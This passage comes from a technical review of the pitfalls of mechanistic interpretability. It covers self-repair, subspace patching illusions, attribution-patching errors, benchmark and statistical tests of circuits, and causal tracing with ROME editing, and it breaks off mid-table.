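Even with a fixed ablation method, measuring components one at a time can mislead. Ablating two components separately makes each seem to contribute 0% if either is enough for the behaviour (an OR), and 100% if the behaviour needs both (an AND). Single-component effects therefore need not sum to 100%. Ablating both inputs of the OR together would reveal the redundancy, but even GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads, has 10,296 pairs to test.

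In these cases both components are active in normal use. Self-repair, as with the Backup Name Movers, is harder to deal with because a later component changes its output only after the ablation. Researchers have to measure the later components before and after the ablation to detect it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its activations with those from other prompts, and compared two measures of the layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect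 it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

The later layers compensated in two ways. Another attention layer contributed more, which is the effect the paper is named after, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer there would therefore understate its direct contribution by a factor of about three. The model compensated this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause of backup heads.

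Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, so the effect might be weaker for single heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested this on ordinary text in several model families, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. It defines self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

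Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete. The amount varied greatly between heads, and also between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. An ablation result therefore can't be corrected by a fixed factor.

Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from a backup component. LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head amplifies the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of only 0.21, so the rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that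 LayerNorm may account for around 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase what the head wrote, and these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

A follow-up study will have to include a backup head in its explanation because the head is a second mechanism, whereas amplification by LayerNorm is a side effect of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda separated the two by freezing the output of every later component except the LayerNorm scaling, then comparing the result with a run in which they froze the scaling too.

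McGrath and colleagues warn that a model may be more likely to withstand the ablation of its more important components. A weak ablation effect is therefore a poor reason to stop studying a component that has a strong direct effect.

### The subspace illusion

Self-repair hides components that matter. Patching can also make a component seem to matter when it does not, especially if researchers patch only a single direction within its activation. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the projections of two activations onto it, patching from run A into run B gives

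patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a localization result can be misleading. The problem appears even in a two-dimensional example, where the first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, such as which of two names came first, and no later component reads it. The second coordinate feeds directly into the output but is always 0 in normal use. The activation is therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and this part of the model contributes nothing to the output.

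We now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. Their projections onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1), and adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch raises the second coordinate from 0 to 1, and the output changes.

| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
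| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal changes the output because the diagonal combines a direction that tracks the concept but is disconnected from the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant. This clearly violates pathway exclusivity. A search for the direction with the largest patching effect will tend to find such diagonals, and many methods for training alignment maps search this way.

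MLP blocks can easily contain illusory directions. A block's hidden layer typically has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream it writes to, so at least three quarters of those dimensions have no effect on the output. Many of these unused directions will still vary with whatever the block can read from the stream. The hidden layer will also contain dormant directions, because the right hidden values can usually make the block write almost anything to the stream. Makelov and colleagues expect to find an illusory direction in nearly every MLP block that lies between two components that communicate through the stream.

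In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers contributes very little to the indirect object identification circuit, yet a trained direction in its hidden layer seemed to encode the position of the repeated name. In an early version of the experiment, patching that direction from a prompt with the opposite name order lowered the correct name's margin by about 1.3 logits, while patching the whole hidden layer raised it by about 0.4. Removing the part of the direction disconnected from the block's output cut its effect to less than a third. Another direction worked even better in a block with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about names.

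The same search succeeded in the residual stream, where they found a direction that reversed the model's choice about 80% of the time on new names and templates. They traced its effect through the Name Movers, as expected from the known circuit. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because information has to pass through it to reach later layers.

Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on how one describes the activation. In the two-dimensional example, one could describe it by its projections onto the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both projections track the concept, and they normally cancel because their effects on the output are equal and opposite. Under this description, the patch worked as intended by changing one of two genuine representations of the concept and leaving the other alone. Makelov and colleagues point out this equivalence, but they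 reject this description for real models because it would require perfectly cancelling pairs in MLP blocks throughout the network, which they find implausible.

Zhengxuan Wu and others, several of whom had developed the search method, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

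The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree over whether splitting a direction into a disconnected part and a dormant part is enough to discredit it, and over whether the fault lies in subspace patching or in how one team applied it. The reply is somewhat persuasive on the first point. Most of an MLP block's hidden layer is disconnected from the output, so almost any trained direction will have a disconnected part, including a direction the model uses. Checking whether the connected part varies with the concept in normal runs is more informative. On the second point, the result from the block with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues, at least for searches like theirs.

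Later methods are designed to avoid the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides activations into subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible, rather than maximising the patching effect. In the two-dimensional example, the projections onto the two diagonals are always equal, so each determines the other and the method would not choose that division. This is a good reason to expect fewer illusions, but it is not a measurement of how many remain.

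### Errors in attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a model with thousands of heads and far more neurons. Attribution patching uses the slope of the output to estimate the effects of all components at once. If M(a) is the margin as a function of one component's activation a, and δ is the change a patch would make, then the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a) and the estimate is δ times the slope of M at a.

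The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between the two points, but can be badly wrong if M curves. For example, if M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the margin rises from 1 to 9, a true effect of 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with true patching effects in 14 model-task combinations, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They expressed the average error for the five components with the largest true effects as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction for curvature.

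| Task | Error of attribution patching | Error after five-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (5 models) | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Choosing a number greater than one in the prompt (4 models) | 7–44% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Factual recall (5 models) | 42–69% | 32–64% |

These errors can change which components a team decides to study. In GPT-2, one head in layer 4 ranked 7th by its true effect on indirect object identification but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. A team that kept only the top 20 would have missed it. Attribution patching still recovered 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. For factual recall, the errors are large enough that the estimates are at best a rough guide. Zhang and Wang made the corrupted prompts for that task by inserting a random token, which may have produced larger changes,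 and so larger errors, than a careful swap of words.

Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Some earlier fixes relied on predicting the error from a component's own activation function, but Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between that function's curvature and the curvature of the whole network's response, which was 2 to 66 times larger.

The correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example with a², H is 2 and the term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the true value of 8. Real networks also have higher-order terms, and a single correction can overshoot. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

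Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The misranked head in GPT-2 scored 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

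One proposed method screens every component with attribution patching, uses a score to flag the uncertain ones, and corrects only those. It reportedly achieves 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the computation. That saving is doubtful because computing the score requires the same second-order term as the correction, so anyone who has the score already has the one-step correction. For a single component, the method is also slower than exact measurement, since it takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while an ordinary activation patch takes one forward pass. Unless an implementation can share work between components, a team with a short list of candidates would do better to patch each one directly.

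Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the activation patching result. The misleading effects of noise, probability metrics and self-repair would all remain.

### Checks to run before a follow-up study

Several checks need no new runs of the model. A team that has saved the model's outputs can compute the logit margin as well as the probability, and the spread across prompts as well as the average. If it has also saved the heads' activations, it can compare each head's direct effect with its ablation effect to find heads whose importance may be hidden by self-repair.

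Changing the replacement value, corrupting a different word and patching in the opposite direction each require repeating the original experiment. For GPT-2 Small, patching every head on 500 prompts takes 72,000 short runs, a small job for one GPU. In a larger model, a team can repeat the experiment only on the components it intends to study. If it found them by attribution patching, it should patch them directly, along with some components that ranked just below the cut-off. The team in the GPT-2 example would have found the missing head if it had patched its top 40 heads instead of its top 20.

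If a result depends on a single direction, the team should also patch the whole component. For a direction in an MLP block's hidden layer, they should then remove the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore and patch again. Both tests take a few lines of code. If patching the whole component has no effect and the direction loses most of its effect once that part is removed, the team should look for the concept in the residual stream before trying to explain the block. A third test, training a direction in a block with random weights, takes longer, but still far less time than a follow-up study.

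Searching for redundancy takes the most compute. Testing all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small on the same 500 prompts would take more than 5 million runs, and testing larger groups would take far more. A team can reasonably begin a follow-up study without such a search if it ablates its chosen components together and checks how much of the behaviour remains.

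## Tests against known answers and against chance

A localization result can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Repeating a patch with other words or another metric shows whether methods agree, but not whether they are correct, because nobody knows the right answer in an ordinary language model. Some researchers therefore plant a mechanism in a chosen place and see whether a method finds it. Others estimate what a method would return if there were nothing to find, and compare the real result with that.

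### Circuits built into small models

The simplest way to know a model's circuit is to write it yourself. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so its user knows which heads and MLP blocks implement the program. But most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, so a method that works on a Tracr model might fail on a trained network.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers that look more natural than Tracr models. They took 85 circuits from Tracr models and a simplified version of the indirect object circuit, and assigned each step to a part of a new network. During training, they copied an assigned part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, made the same swap in the original circuit, and penalised the network when the two outputs differed. They also swapped activations in parts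 outside the circuit and penalised the network if its answer changed. In networks trained without this second penalty, parts outside the circuit still affected the output.

They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. The score was roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, did well. A variant of attribution patching that averages the slope over ten points instead of using one also did well, and its scores did not differ statistically significantly from ACDC's. Ordinary attribution patching did badly. ACDC also beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to decide which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

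In an earlier comparison on hand-found circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. But a hand-found circuit may be wrong, in which case a method is scored lower for finding something the researchers missed. Planted circuits avoid this problem, but planting them can distort the ranking in other ways. These models had very small gradients, which puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gradients may be small because Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they passed every swap.

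The "known" circuit also depends on the type of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output. Replacing activations with zeros made parts outside the circuit affect it as well, because the training penalty allows those parts to contribute a constant.

To test realism, Gupta and colleagues compared planted models, Tracr models and ordinarily trained networks on 11 tasks, ablating everything that ACDC had rejected in each. After ablation, accuracy in the planted models tracked accuracy in the ordinary networks more closely than accuracy in the Tracr models did. This is a good reason to prefer planted models to Tracr's, but each planted model is tiny and performs only one algorithm. Gupta and colleagues accept that the results may not represent larger models. They still regard the benchmark as a worst-case test,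 because they expect that a method that fails on it will not give faithful circuits in a state-of-the-art model.

### From planted circuits to language models

Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) cast doubt on that argument. The benchmark scores methods on a planted circuit from InterpBench and on four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and includes each model only on tasks where its accuracy is at least 75%.

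Since nobody knows the true circuits in the natural models, the benchmark measures faithfulness there, using the margin m between the right answer to a prompt and the right answer to a corrupted version:

f = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

This has the same form as the restoration score, where m_empty is the margin when every connection takes its value from the corrupted prompt. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1 across those sizes, so 0 is a perfect score.

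*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for eight new methods that three teams entered in the competition, and for several older methods. All the non-random methods in this table are forms of attribution patching.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 (lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 (lower is better) |
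|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Basic, averages as replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Basic, corrupted prompts as replacement | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Slope averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Slope averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Every method easily beats random selection, but a method's rank on the planted circuit is a poor guide to its rank on other tests. Averaging the slope over inputs scored lowest of the non-random methods on the planted circuit but was among the best on indirect objects and arithmetic. Basic attribution patching with averages came second on the planted circuit but was far behind on indirect objects. Basic attribution patching with corrupted prompts, which did badly across the InterpBench models, came within 0.03 of a perfect score on GPT-2 Small.

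Some of this mismatch comes from the scoring. The benchmark ablates connections by replacing their activations with ones from corrupted prompts, which favours methods that used the same replacement to choose their circuits. Also, the score on the planted circuit measures whether a method finds the right connections, while the score on the natural models measures whether the connections it finds reproduce the behaviour. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour while leaving out heads the model uses, as the 13-head version of the indirect object circuit did.

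A method that does well on one natural model may do poorly on another. One competition entry, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a distance of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random selection had 0.72. Another entry was among the best on most tasks but had a distance of 0.45 on simple multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for basic attribution patching. None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit. Because results vary this much, a team choosing a method for a new model learns little from the method's average rank and would do better to test it on a task and model close to the team's own.

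### Memorised text planted in chosen weights

Researchers can plant a mechanism in a full-sized language model as well as in a tiny one. Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia did this with text for their 2024 paper *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. For the first of its two benchmarks, INJ, they trained a small set of chosen weights to memorise a new passage and left the rest of the model unchanged. The test is whether a localization method can identify the chosen weights. The other benchmark, DEL, uses passages that the model memorised during its normal training. Nobody knows where the model stores these, so the test is to switch off the neurons a method selects and see whether the model forgets the passage but still remembers others.

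*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that scores on the two benchmarks were positively correlated, so methods that were good at finding planted text also tended to be good at erasing natural text. Integrated gradients, Slimming and Hard Concrete did well on both. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path between two activations. Slimming and Hard Concrete, adapted from techniques for shrinking networks, learn which neurons a model needs to reproduce the passage.

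This is better evidence than the MIB scores that results carry over, because the ranking held up when the text was no longer planted. But every method had trouble erasing the target passage without damaging the model's memory of others. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes the same pattern and takes it as a sign of how intertwined neurons' functions are.

A planted passage has a definite location because the researchers confined it to a few weights. Ordinary training doesn't confine passages this way, and the neurons that matter for one passage usually seem to matter for others too. Even if a method finds the right neurons, it can therefore mislead a team, which might set out to explain how the model stores one passage when those neurons are part of a more general system for recalling text.

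### Hits that arise by chance

Both kinds of planted test show how well a method finds something that is there, but researchers also need to know how often it produces false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in them. They had tested many small regions and, to make a point about common practice, had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment.

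Scanning a language model carries the same risk. Suppose a team tests 1,000 sites, each a component at a particular token position, and the behaviour depends on 10 of them. The test detects a real site 80% of the time (its power) and wrongly flags an irrelevant site 5% of the time. On average, the scan flags 8 of the 10 real sites and 49.5 of the 990 others. Only about 14% of the hits (8 of 57.5) are real, even though the test's false positive rate is 5%.

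Now suppose the team tests the hits again on a fresh set of prompts, with the same power and error rate.

| Stage | Real sites left | Irrelevant sites left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the scan | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After the held-out test | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

The second test takes about a twentieth as much work as the first, since it covers only the hits, and it raises the chance that a given hit is worth studying from one in seven to nearly three in four. It also discards 1.6 of the 8 real sites on average. That loss is acceptable when a team wants one good place to start a follow-up study, but less so when it wants a complete circuit. The team could instead divide the original scan's 5% threshold by 1,000, which would leave almost no false hits but require more prompts to detect the weaker real effects.

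Testing on held-out prompts protects only against errors that vary from one sample to the next. Suppose 10 of the false hits come from the way the team corrupted its prompts. If the held-out test uses the same corruption, those false hits will probably pass again. About 18 sites would then survive, of which 6.4 are real, and the share of survivors that are real would fall from 72% to 35%. New prompts built from the old templates have a similar weakness. The held-out test should change whatever the team suspects of causing false hits, such as the templates or the corruption. Even a simple held-out test can be decisive. In a study of authority hints, covered later, the scan result failed on held-out data.

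The example also treats the 1,000 sites as independent, but in a transformer they aren't. Neighbouring layers share most of what is in the residual stream, so a chance pattern that makes layer 12 look important will often do the same for layers 11 and 13. The average number of false hits is still 49.5, but they tend to cluster, so one scan may return very few and the next a whole band of adjacent layers. Such a band looks convincing because several sites seem to agree, but they may amount to a single observation. Dividing the threshold by the number of sites is still a valid correction, though stricter than necessary. To learn how large a band chance can produce, a team can shuffle the labels on its prompts, rerun the scan, and record the largest band, repeating this many times with a new shuffle each time.

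### Comparison with random networks

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on effects that remain after this correction but also appear in an untrained network. Its example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. 300 film-review sentences were run through the network, and the activations were averaged over each sentence. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance.

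The individual correlations were weak, and the paper reports that they are unlikely to survive a correction. The probe result is harder to dismiss because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. A review containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn to use the difference, but a follow-up study of how this network computes sentiment would still find nothing.

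The paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on copies with random weights, and using the random results as the null model. For example, if a probe scores 85% on the trained network and 75% on the random ones, where guessing would score 50%, training accounts for 10 of the 35 points above chance. In the paper's probing tests, this comparison eliminated some findings and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

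Randomising all of a model's weights is only one possible comparison. A team can randomise a single block to check whether a finding depends on what that block has learned, which is how Makelov and colleagues showed that their direction was illusory. It can also rotate the activations at random to check whether the choice of neurons matters, or use a partly trained copy to see whether the finding appears before the model has learned the behaviour. The paper describes all of these tests as a low bar. Passing them shows that a result depends on something the network learned, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the result, which is the problem of identifiability.

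Comparisons with randomly initialized networks are most useful for probes and learned alignment maps, because both can be fitted to any network. They are less useful for ordinary activation patching. A randomly initialized GPT-2 Small does not reliably assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John" when "Mary" is correct, so a patch has almost no margin to restore, and nearly any result in the trained model will look impressive by comparison. It is better to compare patching results across components of the same trained model.

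### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this kind of comparison into formal tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were already known because they came from Tracr models. Researchers had found the other four by hand. Two of those were in GPT-2 Small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for choosing a number larger than the one in the prompt. The other two were in toy models, one for induction and one for predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

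Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outperform the full model on about half the prompts and underperform it on the rest. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should make a noticeable difference. To define "noticeable", Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, removed connections from those paths, and measured how much the output changed.

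| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater number | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Both circuits from a real language model failed all three tests. The minimality result is perhaps the most surprising, because all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality check. Shi and colleagues tested individual connections instead of heads, and compared them with randomly chosen ones. They could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the greater-number circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. A team starting a follow-up study of the greater-number circuit would want to know this before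 trying to explain every connection in it.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the null hypothesis in both is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes if the data fail to reject it. With too few prompts, a bad circuit would also pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit whose margin is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half would pass.

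The study's two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a given size. All four circuits did clearly better than chance. The indirect object and greater-number circuits passed even against random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections, and the two from toy models passed against random circuits that contained 30%.

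The 90% figure is less remarkable than it seems, because a large random circuit can easily lack something essential. If a behaviour needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the circuit will have all 20 only 12% of the time. Shi and colleagues reason that if the candidate is the true circuit, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains the whole candidate. The induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the Python circuit, although their sufficiency results looked similar.

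In the other flexible test, ablating the circuit has to do more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits found by hand passed when the random ones came from the rest of the model, but the Python circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

Oddly, ablating the greater-number or indirect object circuit in this test did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from swapped-word prompts. The effect disappeared when the activations were replaced with zero. Perhaps the extra damage comes from mixing activations from two prompts, which doesn't happen when the entire model's activations are replaced. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

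### Variation between samples

Beating random circuits does not show that a method would find the same circuit again. A team usually runs its method once, on one set of prompts, and studies the circuit it gets. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, treats that circuit as an estimate with a variance, like the average of a sample. It measures overlap using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43, so even a circuit that keeps most of its connections can score below one half. No method consistently produced more tightly clustered circuits than the others, so a team can't avoid the problem by choosing a better method.

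A team can, however, measure the variation in its own results. One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe did so by resampling the training prompts many times. It then discarded connections that did not consistently help or consistently hurt the behaviour across samples. Together with two other changes to how the team selected connections, this gave some of the best distances in the competition, though the same entry did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

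Resampling takes little compute with attribution patching, because a team can save each connection's score on each prompt and draw new samples from the saved scores. A head that appears in 19 of 20 resampled circuits is a safer subject for a follow-up study than one that appears in 11. A stable head can still be the wrong one, because an artifact of the corruption method would also recur in every sample.

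The size of the units matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the same parts recurred across a task in circuits made of whole components, but few neurons recurred in circuits made of neurons. Circuits made of learned features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like the neuron circuits. All the component and neuron circuits passed tests of necessity, so a necessity test would not have revealed that a team's list of neurons was unstable.

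### Negative controls

A stable, statistically significant effect may still have little to do with the behaviour under study. In laboratory science, a negative control is a case where the effect should not occur if the explanation is right. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* (ICML 2026) proposes a standard set of such controls, called mechanistic unit tests after the short automatic checks that programmers run on their code.

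To see how they work, suppose a team claims that a few heads detect negation, because ablating them makes a model treat "The film was not good" as praise. The protocol would then require four things:

- The effect survives irrelevant rewording. Ablating the heads should do the same to "The movie wasn't good".
- The effect is absent from matched negatives, which look similar but lack the property. "Not only was the film good, it was short" contains the word "not", but the film was good. If ablating the heads changes the model's reading of this sentence as much as it changed the original, they may be responding to the word.
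- The intervention does little off-target damage. The model should still be able to do arithmetic or continue a story.
- The heads do better than a cheap baseline of the same size, such as the same number of heads chosen at random or by a simple rule.

Stronger interventions usually do more damage of every kind, so the paper recommends plotting the effect on the target behaviour against the damage elsewhere over a range of strengths. If intervening on either of two sets of heads halves the target behaviour, but the first intervention causes a 5% loss on other tasks and the second a 40% loss, only the first set is a good candidate for a mechanism specific to negation.

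The evidence for the protocol itself is thin, consisting of a controlled case study and what the paper calls a small pilot on distilgpt2, a six-layer compressed version of GPT-2 Small. Some interventions that looked successful when judged only on the target depended on particular words or mishandled negation. This shows that such failures can go unnoticed, but a pilot on one very small model can't show how common they are in published work. The paper presents the tests as a way to reject claims about mechanisms, not as a new way to find mechanisms.

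The evidence for the off-target control is stronger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than others. Circuits of whole components were stable, but they overlapped heavily across tasks, and ablating them damaged other tasks as much as their own. Ablating neuron circuits did far more damage to their own task than to any other, but those circuits were not stable. A team that finds a stable set of heads should therefore ablate it on a few unrelated tasks before trying to explain its role in a single task.

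Comparing a circuit with random heads is useful only if the team has predicted the direction of the effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped heads that tend to be active together, then compared the damage from ablating each group with that from ablating random heads. In Pythia 1B, ablating a group of 25 heads spread over seven layers did 2.05 standard deviations more damage than ablating random heads, a real but small effect for such a large group.

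A group in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLP blocks, had passed all the earlier statistical filters. Ablating the group had an effect that differed from the effect of random ablation by 5.64 standard deviations on one set of text and 12.94 on another, but both differences were opposite to the predicted direction. A team that looked only at the size of the difference would have ranked this group near the top of its list for further study.

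## Whether localization shows where to change a model

One would expect the best place to edit a fact to be where the model stores it, and better edits are a common reason for localizing a behaviour. Editing also tests localization harder than comparisons with random heads or shuffled labels do, because researchers have to use the result to predict the outcome of a different experiment, in which they change the model's weights. Most of the evidence comes from studies of factual recall.

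### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise as the corruption. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
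2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of these vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researchers put back the saved activation at one token and one layer. Later layers then compute from this mixture.

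Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. If P is the probability of the right answer, then

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_restored − P_corrupted

Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but the model is about to produce its answer there. The earlier site was the new finding, and MLP blocks seemed to be responsible for it, since restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

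A restored activation might matter only because later MLP blocks process it. To check this, Meng and colleagues fixed that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values and repeated the restoration. Activations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing attention at its corrupted values did not have this result. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and add stored information about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

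The tracing result is less certain than it seemed in 2022, because Zhang and Nanda found barely any peak when they swapped words instead of adding noise. But Meng and colleagues did not rely on tracing alone.

### Rank-one editing

If middle MLP blocks store facts, changing one block's weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues built rank-one model editing (ROME) on this idea. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory. The block's hidden activations at the subject's last token form a key k that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is the value, which carries the subject's properties.

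To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject, which gives k\*. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing its idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally, it changes W so that k\* produces v\* and other keys produce nearly the same outputs as before:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

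C records which hidden activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives W_new k\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by v\* − Wk\* multiplied by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), the output for a subject with the key (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for one with the key (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% as much as the output for k\*. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore also change the outputs for landmarks that the model represents in a similar way.

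Meng and colleagues tested model edits with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each statement comes with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change. They edited GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements and checked whether the model gave the old or the new answer a higher probability.

| | New answer preferred, original prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | True answer preferred, similar subjects |
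|---|---|---|---|
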